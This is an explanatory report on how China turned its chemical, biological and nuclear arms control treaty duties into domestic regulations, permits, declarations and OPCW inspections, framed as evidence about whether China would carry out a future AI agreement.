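# How China carried out its chemical, biological and nuclear arms control duties in domestic law, and what that implies for an AI agreement

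## What the treaties require and how a duty becomes a Chinese rule

China belongs to the main treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and over four decades its government has written domestic rules to carry them out: regulations, lists of restricted goods, licences, reporting forms and arrangements for foreign inspectors. Such rules are needed because the treaties bind states, while companies, laboratories and institutes make and sell most of the chemicals, pathogens and equipment at issue. People discussing an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) want to know whether China would carry one out, and its record with the weapons treaties is one of the few sources of evidence.

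### Four kinds of duty

A weapons treaty can require a government to ban an activity, license an activity that stays legal, report to other states or an international body, and admit inspectors. A ban on making nerve gas affects almost no one in a modern chemical industry, but firms that have never had anything to do with weapons may have to report their production or open their plants to foreign inspectors.

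The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, contains all four. Its members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons (*General Obligations*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Article VII requires each member to forbid everyone on its territory to do what the treaty forbids the state, back the ban with criminal law, and extend that criminal law to its own nationals abroad (*National Implementation Measures*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Each member must also name a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and tell the OPCW what laws it has passed. The treaty leads to licensing less directly. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules and limits what members may do with each, and governments commonly use permits to stay within the limits. Plants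 that make scheduled chemicals, and many that make ordinary organic ones, are subject to state control and reporting and to OPCW inspection (*Information About the Convention*, India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention).

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, requires much less. Members must prohibit and prevent the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons on their territory, and must not pass such weapons to anyone. The treaty has no inspectors to check compliance. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, which has never used its power to investigate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. China, as a permanent member of the Council, could veto an investigation of itself.

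The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 sets different duties for the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including China, than for its other members. China must not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state make them. It may sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty's main domestic consequence for China is therefore control over exports. Non-nuclear members must also accept safeguards on all their own nuclear material, but the five nuclear powers do not have to. *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2003), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, says that China placed civilian facilities under safeguards voluntarily.

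The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 would oblige members to prevent any nuclear explosion under their jurisdiction, take part in a worldwide monitoring network and accept on-site inspections. It is not in force. China has signed but not ratified it, so under general treaty law China has little obligation beyond not defeating the treaty's purpose.

### Treaties, supplier groups and political commitments

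Many of the items China controls do not appear in any treaty. Supplier groups are informal arrangements in which exporting states agree on common control lists and conditions of sale. The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group cover nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles. These groups have no inspectors and create no legal obligation; each member applies the agreed list through its own export law. A state can also copy a list without joining. China joined the Zangger Committee in 1997 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, but it belongs to neither of the other two groups. Even so, China's State Council Information Office said in 2003 that Chinese lists covered "virtually all" the items on the nuclear and Australia Group lists, and that its missile list had generally the same scope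 as the MTCR's.

A political commitment is looser still, because it is a promise between governments that does not bind them in law. No treaty bans the sale of missiles, and China's commitments on missile exports began as political ones. In 1992 it declared that it would act in line with the MTCR's guidelines. In 1994 it promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. A published regulation followed only in August 2002.

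The categories can overlap. BWC members have agreed to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on laboratories, outbreaks and defence research. This is a political commitment attached to a binding treaty.

### From Beijing to the factory

In China, the State Council (the cabinet) concludes treaties, and the National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee, which sits between full sessions, ratifies the important ones. *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023) restates this division of labour and places foreign relations under the leadership of the Communist Party. Treaty-making rules in force since January 2023, which the government described as building on earlier practice, set out the steps before signature. Government lawyers must check a draft for conflict with domestic law, and a treaty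 that touches vital national interests goes to the Party's Central Committee before China concludes it, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). The rules also list ten types of treaty that need the Standing Committee's approval.

That approval can be very short. In December 2004, the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides. Its decision, *全国人大常委会通过决定批准“鹿特丹公约”*, contains only a clause approving the treaty and a statement that it would not yet apply to Hong Kong, with no instructions for importers on matters such as which form to fill in.

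The working instructions come from lower-level legislation. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) covers laws, which the legislature passes; administrative regulations, which the State Council issues; and rules, including those of the ministries. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains that ministries and commissions are among the bodies that can issue binding "departmental rules". In English, these rules are usually titled "measures" or "detailed rules". Each level must be consistent with the ones above it.

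A rule's rank matters in practice because only a law can create a crime. The State Council could set fines for chemical firms on its own authority, but the specific offences of illegally making, trafficking or stockpiling toxic substances had to come from the Standing Committee. It added them to the Criminal Law in December 2001, more than four years after the CWC took effect.

The lowest level is the annexed list, which names the goods. It is separate so that officials can change it without amending the regulation. For example, the government added ten chemicals to the controlled chemicals list in 1998 and updated the list again in 2020.

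The duty to report shows how the levels fit together. The CWC requires the Chinese state to make yearly declarations of the production, consumption and transfer of scheduled chemicals. It does not specify which Chinese office firms must report to, in what format or by what date, or what happens to a firm that refuses.

The State Council's *中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例* (1995), the Regulations on the Administration of Controlled Chemicals, requires producers, traders and users to report their data and what the chemicals are for to the national or provincial chemical-industry department. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (2018), the current detailed rules, requires firms to file a set statistical form through the ministry's data system so that the ministry can complete the national declaration. A plant manager can check the list of controlled chemicals to see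 whether the plant's product is covered.

Hong Kong still needed a local law to implement the CWC after Beijing had extended the treaty to the territory. Officials there drafted a bill, which they described in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *化學武器（公約）條例草案* (2001). Hong Kong has a common-law system in which treaties need local legislation, so the case does not carry over directly to the mainland, where the Constitution leaves the domestic rank of treaties unsettled. But the practical gap is the same in both places, because Article VII requires each government to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes" and leaves it to write the detailed rules.

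The legislature has since attached a condition to implementing treaties. Under Article 31 of the Law on Foreign Relations, the state takes "due measures" to implement its treaties, but implementation "shall not undermine the sovereignty of the State, national security and public interests". Under international law, a country cannot use its own statute as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Inside China, though, the clause gives officials a legal ground for not implementing a treaty fully. It came decades after the rules of the 1990s, so it did not shape them, but it would apply to any new agreement.

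### The order of events

China has not always acted at the highest level first. By the time the CWC bound China, Chinese firms already had a regulation, a list and a set of detailed rules to follow. China signed the treaty on 13 January 1993. The State Council issued the controlled chemicals regulations on 27 December 1995, a year before the Standing Committee decided, in December 1996, to ratify the treaty. The first detailed rules, the Ministry of Chemical Industry's *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则* (1997), followed on 10 March 1997. China deposited its instrument of ratification, the formal document that commits a state internationally, on 25 April, four days before the treaty entered into force.

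In Article 1 of the 1995 regulations, the State Council gave their purpose as managing controlled chemicals, protecting citizens' safety and protecting the environment. The regulations did not mention the CWC, so they could operate before the treaty did. The ministry did not list implementing the CWC as a purpose until 2018, when it did so in the opening of its detailed rules.

Two small errors in official summaries together obscure the fact that China legislated before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says China "ratified" on 25 April 1997, which is the date of deposit. The ministry's *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) lists the regulations among the laws that China has promulgated and revised since the 1996 decision, although they were a year older.

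The table below lists China's international steps alongside its main domestic rules. Most of the dates come from two lists by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *List of Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaties that China has Joined* (2008) and *China's Non-proliferation and Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2025). The second list omits the 2002 missile rules and the 1998 rules on nuclear dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), so those entries come from the 2003 white paper. Rules appear under the year they were first issued unless the entry says otherwise. Other lists use the dates of later versions. For example, a list at the World Trade Organization dates the nuclear dual-use rules to January 2007.

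| Year | Treaties, groups and pledges | Main domestic rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Joins the IAEA; accedes to the BWC (November) | |
| 1987 | | Regulations on the control of nuclear materials |
| 1988 | Signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA (in force 1989); begins yearly BWC reports | |
| 1992 | Accedes to the NPT (March); first missile pledge | |
| 1993 | Signs the CWC (January) | |
| 1994 | Second missile pledge | |
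| 1995 | | Controlled chemicals regulations (December) |
| 1996 | Signs the CTBT (September); Standing Committee decides to ratify the CWC (December) | Controlled chemicals list |
| 1997 | Deposits CWC ratification (April); joins the Zangger Committee | Detailed rules on controlled chemicals (March); nuclear export regulations |
| 1998 | Signs an additional protocol with the IAEA (December; in force March 2002) | Nuclear dual-use export regulations; ten chemicals added to the list |
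| 2000 | Third missile pledge, with a promise to publish rules | |
| 2001 | | Criminal Law amendment on toxic, radioactive and infectious materials (December) |
| 2002 | | Missile export regulations (August); biological dual-use export regulations and measures on further chemicals and equipment (October) |
| 2004 | Joins the Nuclear Suppliers Group | |
| 2006 | | Nuclear export regulations revised |
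| 2018 | | Detailed rules on controlled chemicals rewritten (in force 2019) |
| 2020 | | Export Control Law; controlled chemicals list updated |
| 2021 | | Biosecurity Law in force |
| 2024 | | Single regulation and list for dual-use exports |

The time between China joining a treaty and issuing the related export regulations varied widely. It took eighteen years for biological dual-use exports under the BWC and five for nuclear exports under the NPT, while the chemical regulations came before China joined the CWC. The state may have controlled exports before it published regulations. China's State Council Information Office maintains that under the planned economy the state managed sensitive trade by administrative order, and that this worked. However, outsiders can check internal orders far less easily than published regulations.

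### Implementation, compliance and effectiveness

Arguments about China's record often go wrong because people confuse implementation, compliance and effectiveness. Implementation is what a government does to give an international duty force at home, such as passing laws, naming an office, printing forms and training customs staff. Compliance means that a state's conduct, including what it lets its firms do, matches what the duty requires, however that comes about. Effectiveness is how much a rule changes the problem it was meant to address, compared with what would have happened without the rule.

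A country can comply with a treaty's ban without having implemented the treaty in law, and without the ban having changed its conduct. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 CWC members had reported implementing laws by July 2025, and 130 of those had laws covering all of an agreed minimum. The other 27 members had reported none. One of the 27 might be a small country that has no chemical weapons and wants none. By failing to implement the treaty, it would breach its duty to legislate, but it would still comply fully with the ban on chemical weapons. The ban would have had no effect on its conduct, since it would not have built the weapons anyway.

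Conversely, a government with a complete set of laws could run a secret weapons programme and still be among the 130 in the OPCW's table. The figures are based on governments' own reports, and when a government didn't reply, the OPCW generally carried over its earlier status. Similarly, each entry in the right-hand column of the table above is evidence that China implemented something, but other evidence is needed to establish whether Chinese exporters then obeyed.

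## Licensing the chemical industry under the 1995 regulations

The Regulations on the Administration of Controlled Chemicals have 27 articles, and China's State Council has amended them once, slightly, since December 1995. They implement a weapons treaty by licensing ordinary chemical firms. For most of the controlled chemicals, a company needs permission to build a plant and further permission to start production. It must export the more sensitive ones through a trading company that the government has chosen. Most changes since 1995 have been to the lists and ministry rules issued under the regulations.

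### Four categories

Article 3 sorts controlled chemicals into four categories. Category 1 covers chemicals that can serve as weapons, category 2 covers precursors (chemicals from which weapons can be made), and category 3 covers the main raw materials for making weapons. These three correspond to the CWC's Schedules 1, 2 and 3. Category 4 covers specified organic chemicals other than explosives and pure hydrocarbons. It corresponds to what the treaty calls discrete organic chemicals, a very wide class that includes many dyes, solvents and medicines.

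The Chinese categories match the treaty's schedules closely but not exactly. The schedules balance a chemical's danger against its commercial use. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, while industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. The Chinese definitions depend instead on a chemical's role in making a weapon. Some chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 are themselves toxic, so "precursor" and "raw material" describe them badly. This rarely matters to a firm, because the published list shows its product's category. But Article 3 does not limit the list to chemicals the treaty covers. The ministry in charge proposes the list and the State Council approves it, so China can put a chemical in category 3 that the CWC does not schedule.

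English translations need to be read with care. A law firm's translation of the State Council's *Administrative Rules on Monitored Chemicals of the People's Republic of China* (1995) renders precursors as "semi-finished articles of chemical weapons" and omits the State Council's own approval of category 1 imports from Article 15.

The table lists the Chinese permits alongside the thresholds in the CWC's Verification Annex. Schedule 2 thresholds apply to processing and consumption as well as production.

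| Chinese category | CWC counterpart | To produce | To buy or use | State must declare above (per year) | OPCW may inspect above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule 1 | National approval, in a designated small facility only | National approval | 100 grams; no minimum for the designated small facility | Same |
| 2 | Schedule 2 | National special permit | Provincial permit | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
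| 3 | Schedule 3 | National special permit | No permit | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| 4, with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Discrete organic chemicals | National special permit | No permit | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| 4, all others | Discrete organic chemicals | Filing with the province | No permit | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

### Permits, reports and fines

The rules for Category 1 chemicals come closest to a ban. Under Article 6, a firm or institute may make these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and only in a small facility that the national authorities have designated. The CWC allows each member a "single small-scale facility" of this kind. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China's facility belongs to the Institute of Chemical Defence of the Academy of Military Sciences.

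Articles 7 and 8 require government approval to build, expand or convert a plant that makes category 2 or 3 chemicals, or category 4 chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The province reviews the plan and the national ministry approves it. Both check the plant again when the work is finished, before it may run. Makers of other category 4 chemicals only have to notify the province before they start.

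Articles 9 to 11 require firms to store controlled chemicals in a dedicated warehouse with named staff, log everything that enters and leaves, and report any loss or theft at once to the police and the province. Firms must also get the province's approval for a plan to dispose of spoiled stock.

Buyers of category 1 and 2 chemicals also need approval and must send officials a copy of the purchase contract, but buyers of category 3 and 4 chemicals do not. Only designated trading companies may export or import category 1 to 3 chemicals, or the production technology and special equipment for categories 2 and 3 (Articles 14 to 18). For an export, the buyer's government or a body it authorises must guarantee that the goods will not be used in chemical weapons or passed on to a third country. China requires this guarantee for every destination. That is stricter than the CWC, which requires an end-use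 certificate for Schedule 3 chemicals only when the buyer's country is outside the treaty.

A user that wants to change the purpose it reported must first get approval from the office that granted permission (Article 19).

The penalties are mild. An unlicensed producer first receives an order to correct the violation, and provincial officials can fine it only if it misses the deadline, up to 200,000 yuan (about US$24,000 at the 1995 exchange rate). In serious cases the provincial government can halt production. An unlicensed user gets the same grace period and faces a fine of at most 50,000 yuan. Officials can treat traders more harshly, confiscating their goods and profits at once and adding a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal business. A firm that hides data or obstructs domestic inspectors risks a fine of up to 50,000 yuan. These sums hardly matter to a large manufacturer, and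 the threat of losing a permit probably does more to make it comply.

### What the amendments changed

The 2011 amendment was a routine update. It changed Article 25 so that minor offenders are punished under the Public Security Administration Punishments Law instead of older public order regulations. The State Council left the fines at their 1995 level and left the national powers with "the department in charge of chemical industry", although China had abolished its Ministry of Chemical Industry in 1998.

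The lists of controlled chemicals have changed more. In 2019, CWC members amended the treaty's Annex on Chemicals for the first time, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, according to the Chinese edition of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook*. The additions took effect in 2020, and China revised its 1996 list that year.

The 1997 detailed rules set out application forms, five-year production permits and a reporting network whose computers could not connect to the internet. For category 1 chemicals and other highly toxic ones, the Ministry of Chemical Industry required a "five doubles" system, with two people for each delivery, ledger, lock, shipment and use. The ministry also listed the parts of a plant that Chinese inspectors could examine, from the raw-material store and feed lines to the outside of the reactor and the waste-treatment area. Chinese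 officials copied this list, almost item by item, from the one in the CWC's Verification Annex for international inspections of Schedule 2 plants, and did so before the treaty was in force. They also put financial records, prices, personnel files, research data and patents off limits.

By 2018 the rules were out of date, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) gave two reasons for rewriting them. First, with the destruction of the world's chemical weapons stocks nearly finished, the OPCW was turning its attention to industry, and China had more inspectable plants than any other country. Second, the old rules lacked detail on the conditions, steps and deadlines for permits, while Beijing was trying to make all its permits more regular. The ministry began work in 2016, visited firms, held four meetings with provincial and city regulators and opened a draft to public comment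 for a month. The ministry created no new permits. It counted nine existing permit steps, five of its own and four for local authorities, and specified who decides each one and how fast.

The rewrite tightened the rules on category 2 chemicals most. Sellers and buyers must now check each other's permits and keep copies. A new chapter on international inspections requires plants above the CWC thresholds to answer inspectors' questions, give them access and help with sampling. The ministry dropped the provisions on storage and transport because the general rules on hazardous chemicals already covered both.

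Some enforcement powers shrank. The March 2018 draft included random spot checks on licensed producers, but the ministry dropped them from the final text and kept only a general duty on officials to supervise. The top fine for building a plant without approval fell from 200,000 yuan to 30,000, though officials no longer have to wait for a missed deadline before imposing it. Under the final rules, 30,000 yuan (about US$4,500 at the time) is also the maximum fine for refusing an OPCW inspection, probably because since 1996 the State Council had limited the fines a ministry could create in its own rules to that amount. Refusing an inspection breaches one of the treaty's central duties, yet it carries a smaller fine than breaking the domestic reporting rules, because the State Council set the reporting penalty itself.

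### The national authority and its local offices

China's national authority for the CWC is an implementation office that has moved with each reorganisation of the economic ministries. It began in the Ministry of Chemical Industry and moved to a successor bureau for petroleum and chemicals in 1998, the State Economic and Trade Commission in 2001, and the National Development and Reform Commission in 2003. It has been in MIIT since 2008. Its daily work is to run the data system and coordinate the offices below it.

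A joint meeting of 17 government bodies sits above it. The meeting settles disputes between ministries, proposes changes to the rules and coordinates the reception of OPCW inspectors. An earlier body, a national leading group on the CWC, dates from March 1997, the same month as the first detailed rules.

Under this arrangement, the officials who regulate factories also carry out a disarmament treaty. They know the plants, and managers who need permits have reason to respond to them. But MIIT's wider job is to help Chinese industry grow, which gives it a motive to keep the burden on firms light. The foreign ministry took a similar official position on inspections in its 2023 report, arguing that improvements in industry verification should not add to that burden.

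Provinces have their own offices, as do cities and counties with a large chemical industry. The 2018 rules require governments at each level to fund the work from their budgets. In April 2019 the industry department in Xinjiang, in the far west, passed the new rules down to its prefectures and warned that the region had many small, widely scattered firms with uneven levels of technology (新疆维吾尔自治区工业和信息化厅, 2019). It told local officials to find out which firms made or used controlled chemicals and to send in a table by 1 May. The count may have been routine after a change in the rules, but the regional office still did not assume its register was complete, 22 years after the treaty became binding on China.

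MIIT has kept adding instructions, including trial standards for collecting firms' data and preparing CWC declarations, which it put into force in February 2025 (ChemRadar, *National Controlled Chemicals Data Reporting and Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration Work Standards*, 2025).

The mainland regulations do not apply in Hong Kong and Macao. Each controls its own trade and production under its own legislation, but neither deals with the OPCW directly, and their declarations go through the central government.

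### One plant, from permit to annual report

Triethanolamine is an ingredient in cosmetics, detergents and cement additives. It is also listed in Schedule 3 and in China's category 3. Suppose a company wants to build a plant that can make 1,000 tonnes of it a year.

The company applies to the provincial industry department, which has 20 working days to review the plan. MIIT then has another 20 to decide. When construction ends, the company has 40 working days to ask for an acceptance check. The plant fails if its measured capacity is 150% or more of the design, in this case 1,500 tonnes. The company then has six months to fix the problem. The check is a way to find plants that can make far more than their owners told the government.

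The company can now apply for its production permit. It must show that it has suitable equipment, technical staff, the ability to carry out CWC duties and a clean record for five years. Provincial experts visit the site, and the two levels again have 20 working days each. The two applications can therefore take 80 working days, or about 16 weeks. This excludes site visits, which don't count toward the time limits, and the acceptance check, which has no deadline in the rules. The permit lasts five years, and the company must apply for renewal six months before the permit expires.

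Each year the company uses MIIT's data system to report the past year's output and forecast the next year's. If it later expects to exceed the forecast, it must report this at least 20 working days before the extra production begins. The province checks the figures and MIIT compiles the national declaration. Under the CWC, China must declare past production within 90 days after the year ends and planned production at least 60 days before the year starts.

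The treaty's thresholds decide what happens to the plant's figures:

- At 25 tonnes a year, the company needs its Chinese permit, because the regulations set no minimum tonnage, but China does not have to declare the plant to the OPCW.
- At 120 tonnes, above the 30-tonne line, China must declare it.
- At 900 tonnes, above the 200-tonne line for a whole site, the OPCW may also send inspectors, and Chinese law obliges the company to receive them.

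Forecast output above either threshold has the same effect as actual output. The Chinese system therefore covers smaller producers than the treaty does, and the state can identify them before they grow large enough to require reporting to the OPCW.

The company can sell to a Chinese cosmetics maker, which needs no permit to buy. The company keeps its production records for at least a year (three for category 2). To sell abroad, it goes through a designated trading company, which submits the contract and the foreign government's guarantee, with the final user's name and address. MIIT has 20 working days to decide, and if it approves, the trader collects a licence from the Ministry of Commerce. If the company shuts the plant, it must file a plan for the equipment and remaining stock and hand its records to the local authorities.

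### Asking exporters to police themselves

The regulations rely on officials reviewing every export order. In 2021 MIIT said that each order needed its own application and approval, and that growing exports were straining this system. It proposed a general licence for category 2 and 3 chemicals. Under the draft measures, a firm with a working internal compliance system could use one MIIT approval to ship the same chemical repeatedly to one or more users in a single country. The proposal drew on the Export Control Law of 2020, which allows such concessions to exporters that screen their own sales well.

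MIIT has since tried to define good screening. On 29 October 2026 it published a draft guide to internal compliance for exporters of controlled chemicals, according to a notice carried by the business news outlet Yicai. The department that houses the CWC implementation office wrote the draft, drawing on the Export Control Law, the 1995 regulations, the 2018 detailed rules and the 2024 regulations on dual-use exports. Comments closed on 28 November. The Ministry of Commerce's older guide for dual-use exporters in general provides a model. It starts with a written policy statement that is backed by top management and covers the whole firm.

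A firm that follows a guide of this kind still needs a licence, but following it strengthens the firm's case for a general licence, which gives firms a reason to comply. The government gains a first check inside the company, where staff know the customer, but officials see fewer individual sales before they happen.

### How complete is the legislation?

China's foreign ministry describes the regulations and the lists as a "comprehensive regime" for scheduled chemicals. That is a fair description of how industry is licensed, but Chinese law is less direct on the criminal ban that Article VII of the CWC also requires.

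Criminal enforcement rests mainly on the toxic-substances offences of December 2001, which cover manufacturing, storage, release and theft. The foreign ministry presents them as a measure against terrorism. Penalties for the manufacturing and storage offence are severe, ranging from three years in prison to death. But the offence does not mention chemical weapons by name, and prosecutors have to prove both its toxic-substances and public-safety elements.

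The clearest evidence is a table of China's laws kept by the United Nations' 1540 Committee. Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, requires all states to outlaw the acquisition of weapons of mass destruction by terrorists and other private actors. The committee keeps a table for each country of the laws that do so, based mostly on the country's own reports. China's dates from the mid-2010s. The committee cautions that these tables do not measure compliance, but they show which law a government relies on for each prohibited act.

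For chemical weapons, China answered "yes" for every basic act in its table, from manufacture and possession to use, but the laws it cited differ a good deal. For manufacture, it cited the 1995 regulations, which do forbid unlicensed production. For possession, it cited mainly Article 9 of the Criminal Law, along with one article of the hazardous chemicals regulations. For use, the penalties come from the general offences of endangering public safety. China also cited a 1983 decision on criminals who carry lethal weapons in "hooligan activities" and Article 337, which concerns animal and plant quarantine, which suggests that officials searched existing law for anything that might apply.

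The table overstates the role of Article 9, which gives Chinese courts jurisdiction over crimes set out in treaties that China has joined but does not define a crime or set a sentence. Article 3 of the same law bars punishment for an act that the law has not expressly made criminal, so a prosecutor who invoked Article 9 would still have to charge the offender under another article.

A company that secretly makes a category 1 chemical in an ordinary workshop breaks Article 6 of the 1995 regulations, and prosecutors could almost certainly use the toxic-substances offence as well. The harder case is someone who designs a weapon around an unlisted toxic chemical but has not yet made any. The CWC forbids developing chemical weapons, and it counts any toxic chemical as one if its maker intends it for a forbidden purpose, whether or not it is scheduled. The 1995 regulations cover only listed chemicals.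 The table answers "yes" for development, but the articles of the regulations it cites deal with permits, storage and purchase. Prosecutors might argue, perhaps successfully, that the design work was preparation for a toxic-substances crime, but they would be stretching a law written for something else.

The regulations apply only within China, but the treaty also requires China to cover its citizens abroad. The Criminal Law does cover them, but only through the same general offences.

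Hong Kong's Chemical Weapons (Convention) Ordinance bans the development, production, possession, transfer and use of chemical weapons as such. For the mainland, the foreign ministry's August 2025 account of its implementing laws still lists the 2001 amendment as the only criminal measure. The gap between Hong Kong and mainland law is narrow in practice, since anyone who made a working chemical weapon in China would face very heavy charges under existing law. It is widest for design and assistance at the earliest stages, before there is any toxic substance to seize.

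## Declarations and international inspections of Chinese chemical plants

Each year OPCW inspectors visit some of the plants in China's national declaration to check what the firms reported. These routine inspections do not require any suspicion of wrongdoing. China has received more inspections than any other CWC member, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025).

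### What a declaration contains

A declaration has a national part and a part for individual plants. The national part gives the total amount of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical that the country produced, imported or exported. Other governments compile it in much the same way. Britain's uses returns from companies, universities and government bodies and has no minimum quantity for these chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). The importing and exporting countries both report their trade, so the OPCW can compare the two figures. A mismatch usually results from bookkeeping, but it can also be a sign that a government has overlooked a firm.

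Declarations give less detail about individual plants that handle less dangerous chemicals. For a Schedule 2 plant, the state reports the quantity of each chemical and its purpose. For a Schedule 3 plant, it only has to give a range for the quantity, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. For a plant making other organic chemicals, it gives the location, the main activities and a broad range of output, without naming every product. The OPCW therefore knows rather little about most of the plants on its list until inspectors visit.

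China has been punctual with its declarations. It had submitted 53 annual declarations on its chemical facilities by April 2023, all on time according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists China among the states that had declared their 2025 activities by 31 March 2026.

For 2022, China declared 1,450 plant sites, of which 1,390 were above the thresholds for inspection, about 28% of all the inspectable sites in the world. In March 2008 it reported 1,855 declared sites and 1,737 inspectable ones, about a third of the world total, according to *China Chemical Overview*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The numbers fell even though China's chemical industry grew enormously between the two dates. Mergers and the closure of small plants could explain the fall, as could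 firms failing to report, but the totals alone are not enough to tell which it was.

### How a routine inspection runs

Under the CWC's Verification Annex, the OPCW decides how often to inspect Schedule 2 plants based on the risk posed by the chemicals and the plant. It selects Schedule 3 plants and other organic chemical plants partly at random, also weighing geography and what it knows about each site. The number of inspections of these last two types that a country must accept rises with the number of sites it declares, up to 20 a year, so the limit is the same for a country with 1,300 such sites as for one with 340.

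The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors reach a Schedule 2 plant, and at least 120 hours for a Schedule 3 or other organic chemical plant. In China the notice goes to the implementation office in MIIT, which alerts the province and the company.

The visit opens with a briefing of up to three hours, in which plant staff explain the site, its activities and its safety rules. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that helps American firms prepare for the same inspections, calls this briefing critical to a cooperative atmosphere. The inspectors then tour the declared plant, question staff and compare records with the declaration. They have up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 hours at other plants, unless both sides agree to more. If they want to see another part of a Schedule 3 site to clear up an ambiguity, they must agree with the host government on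 how much access they will have.

Inspectors may ask for samples, mainly to check that the plant contains no undeclared scheduled chemicals. Plant staff normally take the samples while the inspectors watch, and the host can keep a duplicate. At Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, a sample can go to an outside laboratory only if the host government agrees.

Companies worry that declarations and inspections will expose their trade secrets, and several rules protect them. Inspectors may collect only information relevant to the treaty and must keep it confidential. They can set their analytical instruments to identify only treaty-relevant chemicals. The OPCW also keeps governments' information confidential. One country that once had a chemical arsenal has asked the OPCW not to reveal its name, and the OPCW (2025) still calls it only "a State Party" in its report on its work in 2024.

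The inspectors give the host their preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing. They have ten days to write a factual report, and the government's comments go with the report to the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. If doubts remain, the Director-General asks the government to explain. If the explanation does not resolve them, the matter goes to the Executive Council, which has 41 member states.

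The OPCW does not publish these reports, so the public learns the results for Chinese plants from the Chinese government, through short notices that MIIT posts. MIIT reported that in the week of 8 November 2026, inspectors visited two category 4 plants in Suzhou and a plastics plant in Shanghai that makes a category 3 chemical and bears the name of Japan's Mitsubishi Gas Chemical. Two weeks later they visited three more category 4 plants, in Zhejiang and Anhui provinces. Each notice ends with the same findings, that the declaration matched the company's activities and that the company had done nothing the CWC prohibits.

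### How often inspectors come

Official Chinese totals look inconsistent because some cover only civilian plants, while others also include a military research facility and the sites where Japan is destroying chemical weapons that its army left in China.

| Date | Inspections since 1997 | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 621 | All kinds: 475 under Article VI of the CWC (industry and the military facility) and 146 for abandoned weapons |
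| End of 2024 | 701 | All kinds |
| End of 2024 | 508 | Civilian plants only |
| March 2025 | 710 | All kinds |
| 28 November 2026 | 570 | Civilian plants only, 28 of them in 2026 |

Of the 193 inspections that separate 701 from 508, at least 159 concerned abandoned weapons (146 that China had counted by April 2023 and 13 that the OPCW carried out in 2024). Using 701 to measure how open Chinese industry is to inspectors therefore overstates the number of industry inspections by more than a third.

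In its latest count, MIIT numbered the inspections of late November 2026 as the 568th to 570th of civilian industry. Subtracting the 28 inspections in 2026 leaves 542 at the end of 2025, which implies 34 in 2025. At that rate, inspectors visit about one in 40 of China's inspectable sites each year. The world average is closer to one in 25, since the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024 and the Chinese figures imply roughly 5,000 inspectable sites worldwide. China receives the most inspections of any country but relatively few for the size of its industry. The treaty's ceiling of 20 is probably the main reason.

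The visits also vary in depth. In 2024, the average Schedule 2 inspection worldwide took 18 inspector-days (one inspector working for one day), while an inspection of an ordinary organic chemical plant took about eight. That year, 137 of the 200 industry inspections were at ordinary plants.

A lack of money may now limit inspections more than a lack of access. In September, *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reproduced a letter in which arms control specialists said the United States had not paid the $17 million it owed the OPCW for 2026, about a fifth of the organization's budget. The OPCW's financial advisers had warned that it might have to cancel or postpone inspections from mid-August, but inspectors were still visiting Chinese plants in November.

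### Challenge inspections

Routine inspectors go only to sites that a government has declared. If a member of the CWC suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection at any place in that member's territory, declared or not. The accused government cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop the inspection, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

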